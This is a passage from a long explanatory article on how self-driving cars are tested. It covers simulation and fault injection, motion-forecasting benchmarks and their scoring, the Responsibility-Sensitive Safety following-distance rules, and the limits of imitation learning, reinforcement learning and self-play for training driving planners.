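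For Autoware's own track trial, Liu and colleagues installed it in a Lincoln and surrounded the car with virtual traffic. As in the simulation, the car crashed in various ways. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln, which had a green light, braked but still hit it. The agreement with the simulation is encouraging, but only the Lincoln and the track were real. The virtual drivers came from the same kind of model in both trials, so the track trial could not test whether they behaved like people.

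### Comparing the car with a model human

Some crashes can't be avoided by braking, so engineers also ask whether a human would have done better. They reconstruct the event in simulation and replace the automated car with a model of a human driver, which detects the hazard and brakes after a reaction delay. Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on". The newsletter Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes it as a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired. This standard is more demanding than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

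Waymo used such a model after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. The statement doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

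Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down in the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In his newsletter post *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued more broadly that calling a crash physically unavoidable can "ring hollow" given how a competent driver would have responded to the surroundings.

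A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second each second. To hit the girl at 14 miles an hour, the driver must have first seen her about 9 meters away. To hit her as slowly as the Waymo did, the driver would have had to react about 0.3 seconds sooner. But with the same one-second reaction time, a driver going 15 miles an hour would have hit her at about 8, and a driver going 13 would have stopped in time. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but driving slightly slower could have helped as much as reacting faster than a human.

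The official accounts show why the choice of speed matters. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was in a 25-mile-an-hour school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour one. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA described the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB placed it in a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how to judge the car's caution, because several double-parked cars outside a school would be a stronger warning than an ordinary line of traffic.

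Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. Without it, outsiders can't check when an attentive driver could first have seen the child.

Waymo's comparison is still useful for measuring how well the car reacts once a hazard appears. Koopman's "careful and competent" driver is a better standard for the whole event, but is harder to model because someone has to decide how much such a driver would slow down and for what. Until then, a company can choose when the comparison begins and so leave out any mistakes the car made earlier.

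### Simulators that learn, and faults put in on purpose

Engineers traditionally build a simulator by hand, writing rules for how vehicles move and drawing the streets. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what happens next, including how the scene changes when the car brakes or turns. In 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that generates both camera images and lidar data. This lets engineers test perception along with the rest of the software, which the Michigan trial did not do. Such testing matters most for end-to-end models, because they may have no separate perception stage for testers to bypass.

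The curse of rarity also affects learned simulators. A network trained on ordinary driving has seen few crashes, so it is least reliable in the situations that testers care about most. Liu and colleagues also consider simulating realistic human behavior over long periods an unsolved problem. And a simulator may be able to generate a convincing flooded street or falling tree even when testers can't tell from it how often one occurs. Without that natural probability, they can't calculate a weight for the scene, so they can use it to discover that a car fails but not to estimate the car's crash rate.

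Testers can also use fault injection, deliberately introducing errors to see what the car does. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, corrupted the information that passes from perception to planning. They give the example of software that turned an insect on a rear camera into a giant fly blocking the view around the car. Because the errors enter after perception, the same test can apply to cars with different sensors.

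One study ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with false perceptions. Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delayed information and objects that appeared in the wrong direction. A sixth kind, linear drift in objects' positions, brought cars closer together without significantly increasing collisions. A test that counted only crashes would have missed that loss of safety margin. The results cover only one type of intersection, and they show how much harm an error does when it occurs, not how often real sensors produce it.

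### Checking the simulator against the road

Running more simulations can't correct a mistake in the simulated world. If the cyclist in the earlier example swerves once in 100,000 passes in the simulation but once in 30,000 in reality, the estimated crash rate will be more than three times too low, however many passes the testers run. Liu and colleagues name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behavior as two main sources of such errors.

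One way to check a traffic simulator is to see whether its simulated drivers crash as often as real ones. The Michigan simulator produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real traffic, but the researchers had tuned it on crash data, which explains some of the agreement. A harder test would be to tune the simulator on one city and see whether it predicts the crashes in another. Even that would only validate how simulated drivers behave toward each other. People may treat a driverless car differently, for example by cutting in front of it because they expect it to brake.

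The most convincing check would be for a company to publish its simulator's predictions before releasing new software, then compare them with what happens. A prediction of three crashes per million miles would mean about 90 crashes for a fleet that drives 30 million miles on one version. If the prediction were right, the count would typically fall between about 70 and 110, so an error of a factor of two would be clear within one release. Hard braking and near misses are more common, so errors in predicting them would be clear sooner. Deaths are so rare that a simulator could be badly wrong about fatal crashes for many releases before anyone could tell from road data.

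## Experiments on predicting what other road users will do

In the Michigan tests, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. Researchers study errors like this by giving prediction software the start of a traffic recording and comparing its forecast with the rest of the recording.

Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge is a typical setup. The software receives a map and one second of recorded movements for everyone nearby. It must forecast where up to eight of them will go over the next eight seconds, giving six possible paths for each, with confidence scores. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues built the dataset by searching a much larger archive for merges, turns across traffic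 and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. They kept about 104,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six American cities. Other companies have released similar collections, such as Argoverse 2, which has 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds, according to the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

### Why one path is not enough

Suppose a car is approaching a T-junction and is equally likely to turn left or right. In three seconds it will be 10 meters to one side or the other. A program that always predicts "left" is right half the time and 20 meters out the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A program that predicts the average of the two paths is always 10 meters out, so its mean squared error is 100. Training that minimizes squared error therefore favors the average path, which goes straight ahead and off the road, even though the car will turn.

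Forecasting several paths avoids this problem, but each recording contains only one future to learn from. Developers often use "winner-take-all" training, which corrects only the path closest to what happened. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, explain that this often leaves the software with near-copies of one path and no clear ranking among them. Their software generates the paths one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, and the training rewards the earliest path that comes close enough to the recording. Compared with winner-take-all training of the same network, their training method reduced the share of road users for whom all six paths were wrong from 15.0% to 14.6%, but slightly raised the average error of the best path, from 0.556 to 0.570 meters.

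### Scoring a forecast

The two basic measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). If d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances between the forecast and actual positions at each of T moments, then

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T and FDE = d_T

Suppose the cyclist riding at 5 meters a second toward a parked van brakes and stops behind it. After one, two and three seconds, she is 4, 7 and 8 meters further along. The software had forecast three paths. Each position in the table gives the meters forward, then the meters toward the middle of the road.

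| Forecast | Probability | Positions after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings out around the van | 80% | (5, 0), (10, 1.5), (15, 1.5) | 3.8 m | 7.2 m |
| Brakes behind it | 15% | (4, 0), (6, 0), (7, 0) | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
| Mounts the sidewalk | 5% | (5, −1), (9, −2), (13, −2) | 3.2 m | 5.4 m |

Benchmarks usually score only the best path, which here gives a "minADE" of 0.7 meters and a "minFDE" of 1.0 meters. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted path ends close enough to their actual position. At three seconds, Waymo allows an error of 2 meters lengthwise and 1 meter sideways, with tighter limits for slow road users. At the cyclist's speed, the limits are about 1.4 and 0.7 meters. The braking path ends 1 meter short, which is within the lengthwise limit, so this forecast isn't a miss.

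The software scores well even though it gave the correct path a probability of only 15%. Weighting each path's error by its probability gives 3.3 meters, which better reflects how far off the forecast would have been for a planner relying on it.

It takes many forecasts to show whether 15% was the right probability. If the software is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 futures to which it gives 15% will happen. Waymo ranks entries by "soft mAP", which is higher when software gives its correct paths higher scores than its wrong ones. Waymo averages the results over eight kinds of movement, so that rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. The underlying measure, mAP, depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test calibration, although Ettinger and colleagues present it as doing so. Halving every score would leave the result unchanged, but a planner needs the actual probability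 to weigh a small chance of a collision against a delay.

### Forecasting people together

Forecasting each road user separately can produce combinations that won't happen. Suppose two cars are merging into one lane and each is equally likely to go first or wait. Multiplying their separate forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go first and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast can give a 50% chance to each of the two likely outcomes, in which one car goes first and the other waits.

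Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple network to predict vehicles' movements either jointly or separately, and tested both versions on interacting vehicles. Both had an error of 0.65 meters when predicting three seconds ahead. At eight seconds, the error was 3.81 meters for the joint version and 4.16 meters for the separate one. The joint version's advantage appears later probably because momentum largely determines a vehicle's movement in the first few seconds, whatever the other driver does.

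They also measured how much one road user's (A's) movements affect the forecast for another (B). They trained a network to forecast B's movements with and without information about A's future movements, then measured the difference between the two forecasts using KL divergence. The KL divergence exceeded 50 for 45% of pairs in scenes chosen for their interactions, compared with 28% in the standard set.

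A driverless car's actions affect what other drivers do. At a merge, another driver may give way if the car edges forward but go first if it hangs back. The car's planner therefore needs a forecast for each action the car might take. Recordings are a poor source for these forecasts because they contain only the other driver's response to what the car actually did.

### The leaders on Waymo's benchmark

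In experiments with a simple network in 2021, adding a map to the road users' tracks already improved predictions considerably. With tracks alone, the network had a minADE of 2.63 meters when predicting vehicles' movements eight seconds ahead. Adding the map reduced this to 1.54 meters, adding interactions between road users reduced it to 1.36, and adding traffic lights reduced it only slightly further, to 1.34.

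Waymo is not holding formal challenges in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, although researchers can still submit to its leaderboards. Zhou and colleagues won the latest formal contest for joint forecasts, in 2025. Their software missed in 38% of cases, compared with 43% for IMPACT, the next-best entry in their comparison by soft mAP, and 78% for Waymo's own simple baseline. A miss means that none of the software's six guesses was right about both road users. Waymo also picks these scenes for their interactions, so 38% isn't the rate at which driverless cars misjudge ordinary traffic.

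On the easier task of forecasting each road user separately, MTR v3 is the strongest system in Zhou and colleagues' tables. It combines several models, uses lidar data and misses 11% of road users. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, noted that only 8 centimeters of error separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard. The rankings cover only what researchers submit, which might not include the software in any company's cars.

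### More data and computing power

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as the public dataset contains. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to jointly forecast the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds. The models' design came from *MotionLM* (2023), which breaks movement into small standard steps and predicts the next step much as a language model predicts the next word.

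The models improved predictably with computing power C. Their training error followed

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + L∞

where a and b are positive constants and L∞ is a floor that more computing would not remove. To make the best use of ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car. The floor could mean that human behavior is partly unpredictable, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect it comes mostly from limited data, overlapping examples and the basic description of the scene that the models receive.

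The researchers then gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other road users could react. Failures also declined as computing power increased. A "failure" meant either causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues report only the combined total, which shows that larger models drove more like people but doesn't show whether they crashed less.

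A driverless car also records the road users around it, which provides training data with little extra effort. When the researchers trained only on those road users' movements, leaving out the Waymo car's own, ten observed miles were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a Waymo driver. Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so those from other sources might be less useful.

### Where forecasts fail

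Hidden pedestrians are the hardest case, because software that predicts from tracks of past movement can't forecast someone it hasn't detected yet. The girl in Santa Monica, for example, came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's benchmark barely tests such cases. One of its measures, the overlap rate, counts forecasts that run into other road users, but it excludes anyone who wasn't visible when the software made the forecast. A low overlap rate therefore isn't evidence that a car is prepared for a child behind a parked van.

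Bouzidi and colleagues tested three models, MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, on both new locations and unusual behavior. They trained the models on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan, where errors were 7% to 15% higher than on the familiar data. They then picked 50 nuPlan scenes in which the car and another road user would have reached the same point at nearly the same time. In these scenes, errors were 57% to 78% higher than on the familiar data. In this experiment, hard interactions raised errors much more than unfamiliar data did. But a new dataset is only a rough stand-in for a new city, because the sensors and labeling change as well as the streets. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes performance on unfamiliar data as largely unexplored.

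Benchmarks also mostly leave out the forecasting errors that come from perception. Ettinger and colleagues labeled the Waymo dataset with powerful software that used each whole recording, including what happened later, whereas a car has to estimate positions immediately. A more ordinary detector they tried, of the kind a car might carry, made significantly larger position errors. Perception can also misidentify a person altogether, which contributed to a test car's failure to predict that a pedestrian would cross its path in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

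### Does a better forecast make driving safer?

Researchers have not yet shown that predicting recorded traffic more accurately makes a car drive better. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested ten prediction methods with two planners in a simulator where traffic reacted to the car. A method's error on fixed recordings did not correlate strongly with how well the car drove, but its error during the simulated drives did. Different forecasts lead the car to act differently, other drivers respond, and the software soon faces situations that the recordings don't contain. Prediction speed also mattered, because an accurate forecast that arrives late can be less useful than a rougher one that arrives in time.

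Bouzidi and colleagues used their 50 difficult scenes to compare two planners. One planned only for each road user's most likely path. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several possible paths and delayed committing to a plan until it was clearer what would happen.

| Forecast | Error during the drives (minADE) | Collisions in 50 scenes, single-path planner | Collisions in 50 scenes, contingency planner |
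|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recording | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 | 3 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 0.98 m | 8 | 1 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 7 | 4 |
| Simple rules based on current motion | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 9 | 2 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of forecast. The single-path planner had six collisions even with perfect knowledge of the future, whereas the contingency planner had only two with the crudest forecasts. The differences between forecasts are too small to rank them, since one collision against four in 50 scenes could easily be chance. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

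Bouzidi and colleagues noticed another problem that average error doesn't capture. Some prediction software kept switching which path it rated most likely, so the single-path planner had to keep re-planning and drove jerkily. This may explain why that planner scored worst overall with Autobot's forecasts, which changed the most from moment to moment.

These findings seem to conflict with Waymo's, where lower forecasting error accompanied better simulated driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale of one design, while the other researchers compared different designs. So forecasting error may be useful to a company enlarging its own model but a poor guide for choosing between models. Two studies of the car's own planned paths also suggest caution. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that plain distance error doesn't reliably track driving scores.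 In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from runs that ended in collisions were closer to the human path than plans from successful runs.

### Assuming the worst instead of predicting

A car can also avoid relying on probabilities by assuming limits to what others might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed such a system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under its five rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

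The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B), or zero if this is negative

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the total distance the rear car covers before and during braking.

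Suppose both cars are traveling at 13 meters per second. The rear car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 or more. The front car might brake at 8. The minimum safe distance is then 6.5 + 0.25 + 24.5 − 10.6, or about 20.7 meters. If the gap falls below that, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. As long as the assumptions hold, it can't hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the lengthwise rule made with theorem-proving software.

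The guarantee covers only crashes that the car would cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car boxed in on a highway can't stop its neighbors from swerving into it. They also acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the assumed limits. If the front car were assumed to be able to stop instantly, the 20.7 meters would become 31.3, and the rear car would have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary. If the assumed braking limit is too low, a front car that brakes harder than expected can still cause a collision. They want regulators to set these values.

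Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that a car often can't know the right values. The driver ahead may have fitted better tires, and the car's own braking depends on worn brakes, ice, slopes and curves. Assuming the worst case everywhere would be impractical. If the rear car in the example always assumed it could slow by only 1 meter per second each second, as it might on ice, it would have to stay 94 meters back even on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own limits. The car would need to recognize which category it was in, so some uncertainty would remain.

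Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula's minimum distance can be too short to prevent a collision while both cars are still braking. Suppose a car traveling at 20 meters a second can brake at 8 meters per second each second, and the car ahead is traveling at 10 and brakes at 2. Both need 25 meters to stop, so with an instant response the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But because the rear car starts out faster, it would hit the front car unless it began at least 8.3 meters behind. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, which isn't true here. They add a separate calculation for this case.

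RSS still involves a kind of prediction, since someone must decide how hard the car ahead could brake or how suddenly a pedestrian could step out. Unlike a forecast based on tracks, it can cover people the car hasn't seen. Its rule about limited visibility gives the car a reason to slow down beside a parked van even when nobody is visible. How much the car should slow down depends on the running speed assumed for a hidden child.

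## Experiments on training a car to plan and re-plan

A rule about following distance limits what a car may do, but a planner still has to choose the car's path and speed. Engineers often train planners to copy recorded human driving. A planner trained this way can match the recordings closely yet drive off the road within seconds when it controls a car.

### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and differs from a human expert once in 1,000 decisions (ε = 0.001). If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, it should make Tε = 0.1 mistakes over T = 100 decisions, or ten seconds. But a steering error puts the car a little closer to the curb, where the human drivers in the recordings rarely went. The planner has few examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

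*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case for pure imitation as T²ε, which here is 10 mistakes over 100 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a car that is completely lost from then on gets all T − t + 1 steps from t onward wrong. Multiplying these two and summing over 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 wrong steps. Over 200 steps the average is about 19, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

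DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The limit on expected mistakes then becomes roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate per step, and u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 0.1 mistakes if the expert can recover at once (u = 1) and 0.5 if recovery takes five steps. If the mistake can't be undone, u can be as high as 100, which brings the limit back to 10. DAgger can therefore teach a car to steer back from the curb, but may not help once it has pulled out in front of a truck.

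DAgger is awkward to use on real roads because it requires letting a model that still drives badly make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing video game. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of DAgger in a fast simulator, where many copies of the model drive among each other using camera-like images.

Later theory shows that the square law doesn't always hold. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, a different training objective can remove the penalty for longer tasks. But steering is continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with time, even when the system under control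 is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations prevent this, which is an argument for recording recoveries as well as good driving.

### Learning the wrong cause

A planner can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings of the driver almost perfectly. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the camera hadn't shown the dashboard, the model would have had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

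The car's own recent motion can mislead a model in the same way. Drivers mostly do what they were doing a tenth of a second ago, so repeating the last action is nearly always right, except when something new happens. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game with two models that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The model with the history predicted human actions better on unseen recordings, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the experiment's distance measure) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

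This problem persists in current models. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes an end-to-end model for the Autoware project, whose older modular software the Michigan researchers tested. In the model's first closed-loop trial, the car hit nothing in five scenes, but in four of them it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds. The developers traced this to the model's record of how fast the car had been turning. When the record showed a slight turn, the model continued it. When they replayed the scenes with that record set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight. They had not yet tested the change in a live simulation.

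One common remedy is to hide the car's past motion at random during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that ChauffeurNet, an earlier Waymo model, was trained this way. However, this also hides information a planner needs.

### Why good copies can be bad drivers

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording, so it can't reveal either of these failures. The recording puts the car back on the human's path before every decision. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how misleading this can be. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, and scored planners from 0 to 100 both ways:

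| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Formula for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | Small network that copies human driving | 86 | 54 |
| PlanCNN | Larger network that copies human driving | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a network adjusting the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |
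| Human recording | Replays what the driver did | 100 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model is more than twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. The constants a and δ set how hard the car accelerates. It beat every learned planner in closed loop. PDM-Open, the best copier, received no information about other road users at all. It knew only the car's own motion and the center line of its route.

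The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan. In PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust only the remaining six seconds. This doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove, so half of the score came from a part of the plan that the car never used.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic follows a formula similar to the Intelligent Driver Model's, which may favor that planner. But the planner also scored 76 when the traffic repeated its recorded movements, ahead of PlanCNN's 73. A more serious limitation is that every planner received a detailed map and the exact position of everyone nearby. Another limitation is that PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

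Newer open-loop tests score a plan by its likely consequences. NAVSIM checks whether a four-second plan would hit something or leave the road, and how much progress it would make. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes. Distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with driving score across seven planners, where a perfect measure would give −1. NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Eight is a small sample, though, and some planners still ranked differently on the two tests. For example, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive.

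According to the study, penalties for driving too slowly hurt SafeDrive's scores. This is doubtful, because the study also states that the Bench2Drive protocol used for these scores counts slow driving separately. Excessive caution may still have hurt SafeDrive in other ways, such as by making it run out of time.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a test of recovery. The test generates realistic camera views from places near the human driver's path, has the planner produce a new plan from each, and gives more weight to the places where the planner's first plan would have taken the car. Across 83 planners, the results explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. The test is therefore useful for quick comparisons, but it doesn't fully predict closed-loop scores, which also came from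 a simulator.

Planners have improved greatly on these tests. The best one in the 2026 comparison completed 71% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, whereas UniAD, a well-known earlier design, completed 16%. The routes are deliberately difficult, but 71% is still far below what a driverless taxi needs.

### Adding trial and error

Reinforcement learning lets a model experience the results of its own mistakes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their model earned points for matching the human and lost points for coming within about a meter of another road user or the road's edge. Another model picked out the segments most likely to cause a collision or near miss. The table gives the share of segments in which the car hit something or left the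 road, after training on the hardest 10%:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning reduced failures by 38% on the hardest segments, where there was little human driving to copy. Across all segments, cars trained with closed-loop imitation failed about as often and made more progress. Cars trained with reinforcement learning alone drove unnaturally, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

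Other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them, another road user had run into the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording. Real drivers might have braked, so the experiment may understate the benefit.

Self-play trains a driving network without human recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network at Apple to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulation, with up to 150 on a map. Each gained points for reaching its goal and lost points for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The researchers varied the size of these rewards and penalties, so some drivers were cautious and a few would drive against the traffic. When controlling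 one road user, the network had no access to the others' settings and had to learn to cope with all of them. It drove about a billion simulated miles in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Without further training, the network beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, slightly more than the hand-written rules of PDM-Closed, so their lead in 2023 reflected a weakness of imitation rather than of learning in general. The network had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to scenes that began badly or to faulty sensor data, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other road users running red lights. They graded their own model, but published videos of the reported infractions for others to check.

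In a longer test, the network averaged 17.5 years of driving, or nearly 2 million miles, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 515,000 miles per police-reported crash. The comparison means little, because in this test the same network controlled all the traffic, with every driver set to put safety first. The simulation also largely left out perception.

Other researchers have confirmed part of the result. *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of the simulated experience, but it needed a similar amount of computation because its simulator was slower. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to follow Apple's approach with open software, as a step toward driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not perform as well as Apple's.

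*SPACeR* (2025) explains that the main worry about self-play is that drivers trained only with copies of themselves may develop habits that people don't share. For example, they might take turns at a junction in a way that works among themselves but surprises human drivers. *SPACeR* therefore brings back some imitation by adding a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would.

### Models that reason in words

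The latest planners generate a short explanation before they choose a path. At an all-way stop, for example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that other vehicles entered first, then produces a six-second plan to yield. Researchers hope that general knowledge from language training will help in situations that driving data rarely covers.

The best evidence that reasoning improves driving would come from comparing the same model with and without it. *GRAVA* (2026) makes this comparison and reports a closed-loop driving score 20.5% higher with reasoning tied to specific objects in the scene, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the benchmark is internal. *GRAVA* also criticizes earlier models for reasoning that often had little basis in the scene and didn't consistently match what the car did, so a model's sensible explanation is weak evidence that its plan is sensible.

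These models still benefit from trial and error. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of simulated runs in which the car left the road from 24% to 12%, and raised its score for avoiding close encounters from 0.27 to 0.37. The car also drove more conservatively, which may explain some of the improvement. Leaving the road in 12% of runs would be disastrous in a real car, although two Alpamayo models did worse in the same test.

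### Planning again many times a second

A self-driving car plans several seconds ahead, follows the plan for a fraction of a second, then looks again and makes a new plan. At 13 meters a second, an eight-second plan covers 104 meters. If the car re-plans ten times a second, it travels only 1.3 meters before the next plan replaces the old one. It still needs the rest of the plan to check that those 1.3 meters lead somewhere it can safely go.

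Written reasoning takes time, which makes this cycle harder to maintain. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main source of delay in that model, followed by the step that generates the path. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) separates reasoning from acting, so that the car reasons five times a second and acts twenty times a second. At 13 meters a second, the car travels 2.6 meters between rounds of reasoning and 0.65 meters between actions.

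Frequent re-planning corrects for small disturbances, such as a gust of wind, but it doesn't stop errors from compounding. PDM-Open re-planned throughout its drives and still veered off the road, because each new plan extended the errors of the last.

### One first move for several futures

A contingency planner, like the one Bouzidi and colleagues tested, looks for a first move that works in every likely case. *RACP* (2024) writes the cost of such a plan as

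J = J_shared + p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + …

Here J_shared is the cost of the first part of the plan, which is the same whatever happens. Each later J is the cost of one possible continuation, and p is its probability. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest total cost that stays within limits such as a minimum distance from others.

The cyclist from the earlier example is 25 meters ahead of the car, riding at 5 meters a second while the car travels at 13. In two seconds she will either swing out around the parked van or stop behind it and leave the lane clear. If she swings out, the car should stay at least 5 meters behind her.

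| Car's first two seconds | If she swings out, the car must then brake at | If she stops, the car loses about |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 8 m/s² | nothing |
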